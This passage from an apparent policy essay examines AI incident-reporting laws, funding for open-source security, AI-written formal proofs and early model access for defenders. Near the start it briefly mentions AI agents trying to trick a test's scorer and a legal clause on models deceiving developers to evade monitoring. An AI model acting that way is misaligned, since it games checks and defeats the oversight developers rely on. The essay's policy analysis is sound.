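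- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

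The July break-in at Hugging Face may not have met this definition. Nobody died, and the known costs were far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception could have applied, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents were trying to trick a test's scorer rather than the company's monitoring. The Medicare break-in may not have met the definition either.

A developer also wouldn't have to tell either state that a model's weights had been stolen until the theft led to injury or catastrophic damage, when it would be too late for a warning to help. The EU's Code is better on this point because it gives developers who follow it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights.

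The definition fits diffuse threats particularly poorly because the $1 billion in damage has to come from a single incident. If a thousand criminals each used a model to steal $2 million, their thefts would not count, even though they total $2 billion.

The public will learn little from the reports. In California they go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Buyers therefore can't use the reports to compare developers, and insurers can't use them to set premiums.

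Developers do have less to lose by being honest when their reports are kept secret, and Kesari's results suggest that telling a regulator can help if the regulator acts on the information. But the penalty for not reporting is small. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer risks up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

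Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, though Kesari's last row is a reason not to require public notice of every minor fault. One compromise would be for developers to report smaller incidents confidentially to an agency, which would pass technical warnings to other defenders without naming the developer involved.

### Paying for software that everyone uses

A warning about a flaw helps only if somebody can fix it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) writes that many critical open-source projects have very small budgets and can't make security a priority. He recommends that governments concentrate on widely used open-source software that no large company supports, and on the systems that run hospitals, transport, power and water. Governments could provide money, decide which systems matter most, and coordinate the work.

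Paying people to find more flaws may not help. Maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use the same AI tools. Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, has paid staff to fix them. If a volunteer project received that many reports and each took four hours to handle, the total would be about half a year of full-time work.

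AI can also help repair software. Rescorla suggests using it to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. Such rewrites were once too expensive for most projects, but engineers used an Anthropic model to move a program called Bun to one of these languages in less than two weeks. Rescorla is less sure that rewriting makes software safer, because nobody can carefully review that much new code.

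A machine-checked proof reduces the need for such review. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. This kind of work used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that proving the core of one operating system, seL4, correct took 20 person-years.

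Each proof covers only its stated claim. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, for any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that larger inputs are safe or that the library has no other kinds of flaw. Somebody also has to update the proofs when the code changes.

The project still shows how a lower price can solve a free-rider problem. Suppose a proof would save the users of a library $2 million in total, including $50,000 for the largest user. If the proof costs $1 million, it is worth having, but no single user will buy it. If AI lowers the cost to $30,000, the largest user gains by paying for it alone. The proof is then complete, so there is nothing left to underfund. Cheaper effort didn't close the gap for the 100 firms because they could always do a little more. If the proof costs $60,000, no single user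 will buy it, but a subsidy of slightly over $10,000 would make it worthwhile for the largest user.

Anthropic gains publicity for its model from such a project, which is a sound reason to supply a public good. That incentive is less reliable for funding maintenance of the proofs after the publicity has passed.

### Giving defenders strong models first

Developers can also help defenders by choosing who gets a new model first. Under a 2025 proposal for *differential access*, developers would promote models with low-risk hacking abilities to everyone, or to particular defenders. They would manage access to riskier models by checking who users are and monitoring what they do, and would deny the most dangerous models to all but a few trusted organisations.

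Under the proposal, developers would weigh both how much other people depend on a defender and how safely that defender can use the model. A software supplier may deserve access before a company that protects only itself. A hospital may be too poorly protected to hold a powerful hacking tool, but an organisation with access could run test attacks on the hospital's systems and report the weaknesses.

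A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers catch up. Suppose defenders get a model 90 days before attackers have anything similar. If a supplier takes 30 days to fix a flaw and its customers take another 45 to install the fix, the customers are protected in time. A hospital that takes 120 days to install it will still be exposed when attackers catch up, and the published fix may show them where to look. Rescorla warns against drawing general conclusions from Firefox, because Mozilla had early access to Mythos. Most projects will be looking for their flaws at the same time as attackers who have similar tools.

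Anthropic launched the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave an early version of Mythos to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, relies more on checking users' identities, so it can admit many more people. In June the American government let only "trusted partners" use Mythos 5.

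With about 50 members, Glasswing left out nearly every hospital, school, water company and small software firm in the world. Some of these organisations benefit when a member fixes software they use, but nobody in the programme is likely to check the programs they wrote themselves or the settings they got wrong. Attackers who find members' systems harder to break into may also target them instead. Free use of a model is most useful to organisations that already have experts to run it.

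A serious objection to such programmes is that the developer chooses the members, and its commercial interests may differ from the public's. Suppose one place remains, and the candidates are a bank that might sign a $5 million contract and a volunteer whose library protects a million users but who will never pay. The public would gain more if the volunteer got the place. A developer could also exclude a competitor, or use early access to attract customers who fear being left behind.

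Glasswing included some of Anthropic's competitors and an open-source foundation, so its membership doesn't look like just a list of favoured customers. Large technology companies also run software that billions of people use, which makes them sensible choices on security grounds alone, so it is hard to tell from the membership how much commercial interest mattered. Published criteria and an outside body to hear appeals would make that easier to judge. Letting the government choose would avoid the developer's conflict of interest, but officials might favour their own country's firms or companies they get on with.

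Early access could also solve the problem that Naghizadeh and Liu identified. A developer could admit only organisations that agree to share the flaws they find and help pay for repairs to common software. A firm that refused would lose access to the model, so it couldn't free ride completely. But this works only as long as the developer keeps the model from outsiders, including defenders who need it.

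### Which policy fits which failure

| Policy | Failure it corrects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Firms in a supply chain do too little safety work | The standard is weak and covers only the deployer |
| Random audits | Outsiders can't see whether firms obey the rules | Officials gain too little from catching violators |
| Damages | A firm ignores harm to other people | Victims don't sue, or the injurer can't be found or can't pay |
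| Compulsory insurance | A firm is judgment-proof | The insurer can't tell safe firms from risky ones, or losses strike all its customers at once |
| Taxes and subsidies | Firms free ride on shared protection | The government can't tell what the spending achieves |
| Voluntary joint funds | Firms free ride on shared protection | Firms that stay out get almost the same protection |
| Public disclosure | Buyers and other defenders don't know about failures | Customers don't react, or people get too many notices |
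| Confidential incident reports | Officials learn about dangers too late | The definition leaves out most incidents, or officials don't act |
| Public money for open-source code | Everyone uses the code but nobody pays to secure it | The money finds flaws that maintainers have no time to fix |
| Early access for defenders | Attackers get stronger tools before defenders have fixed their systems | Defenders install fixes too slowly, or those who need help most are left out |
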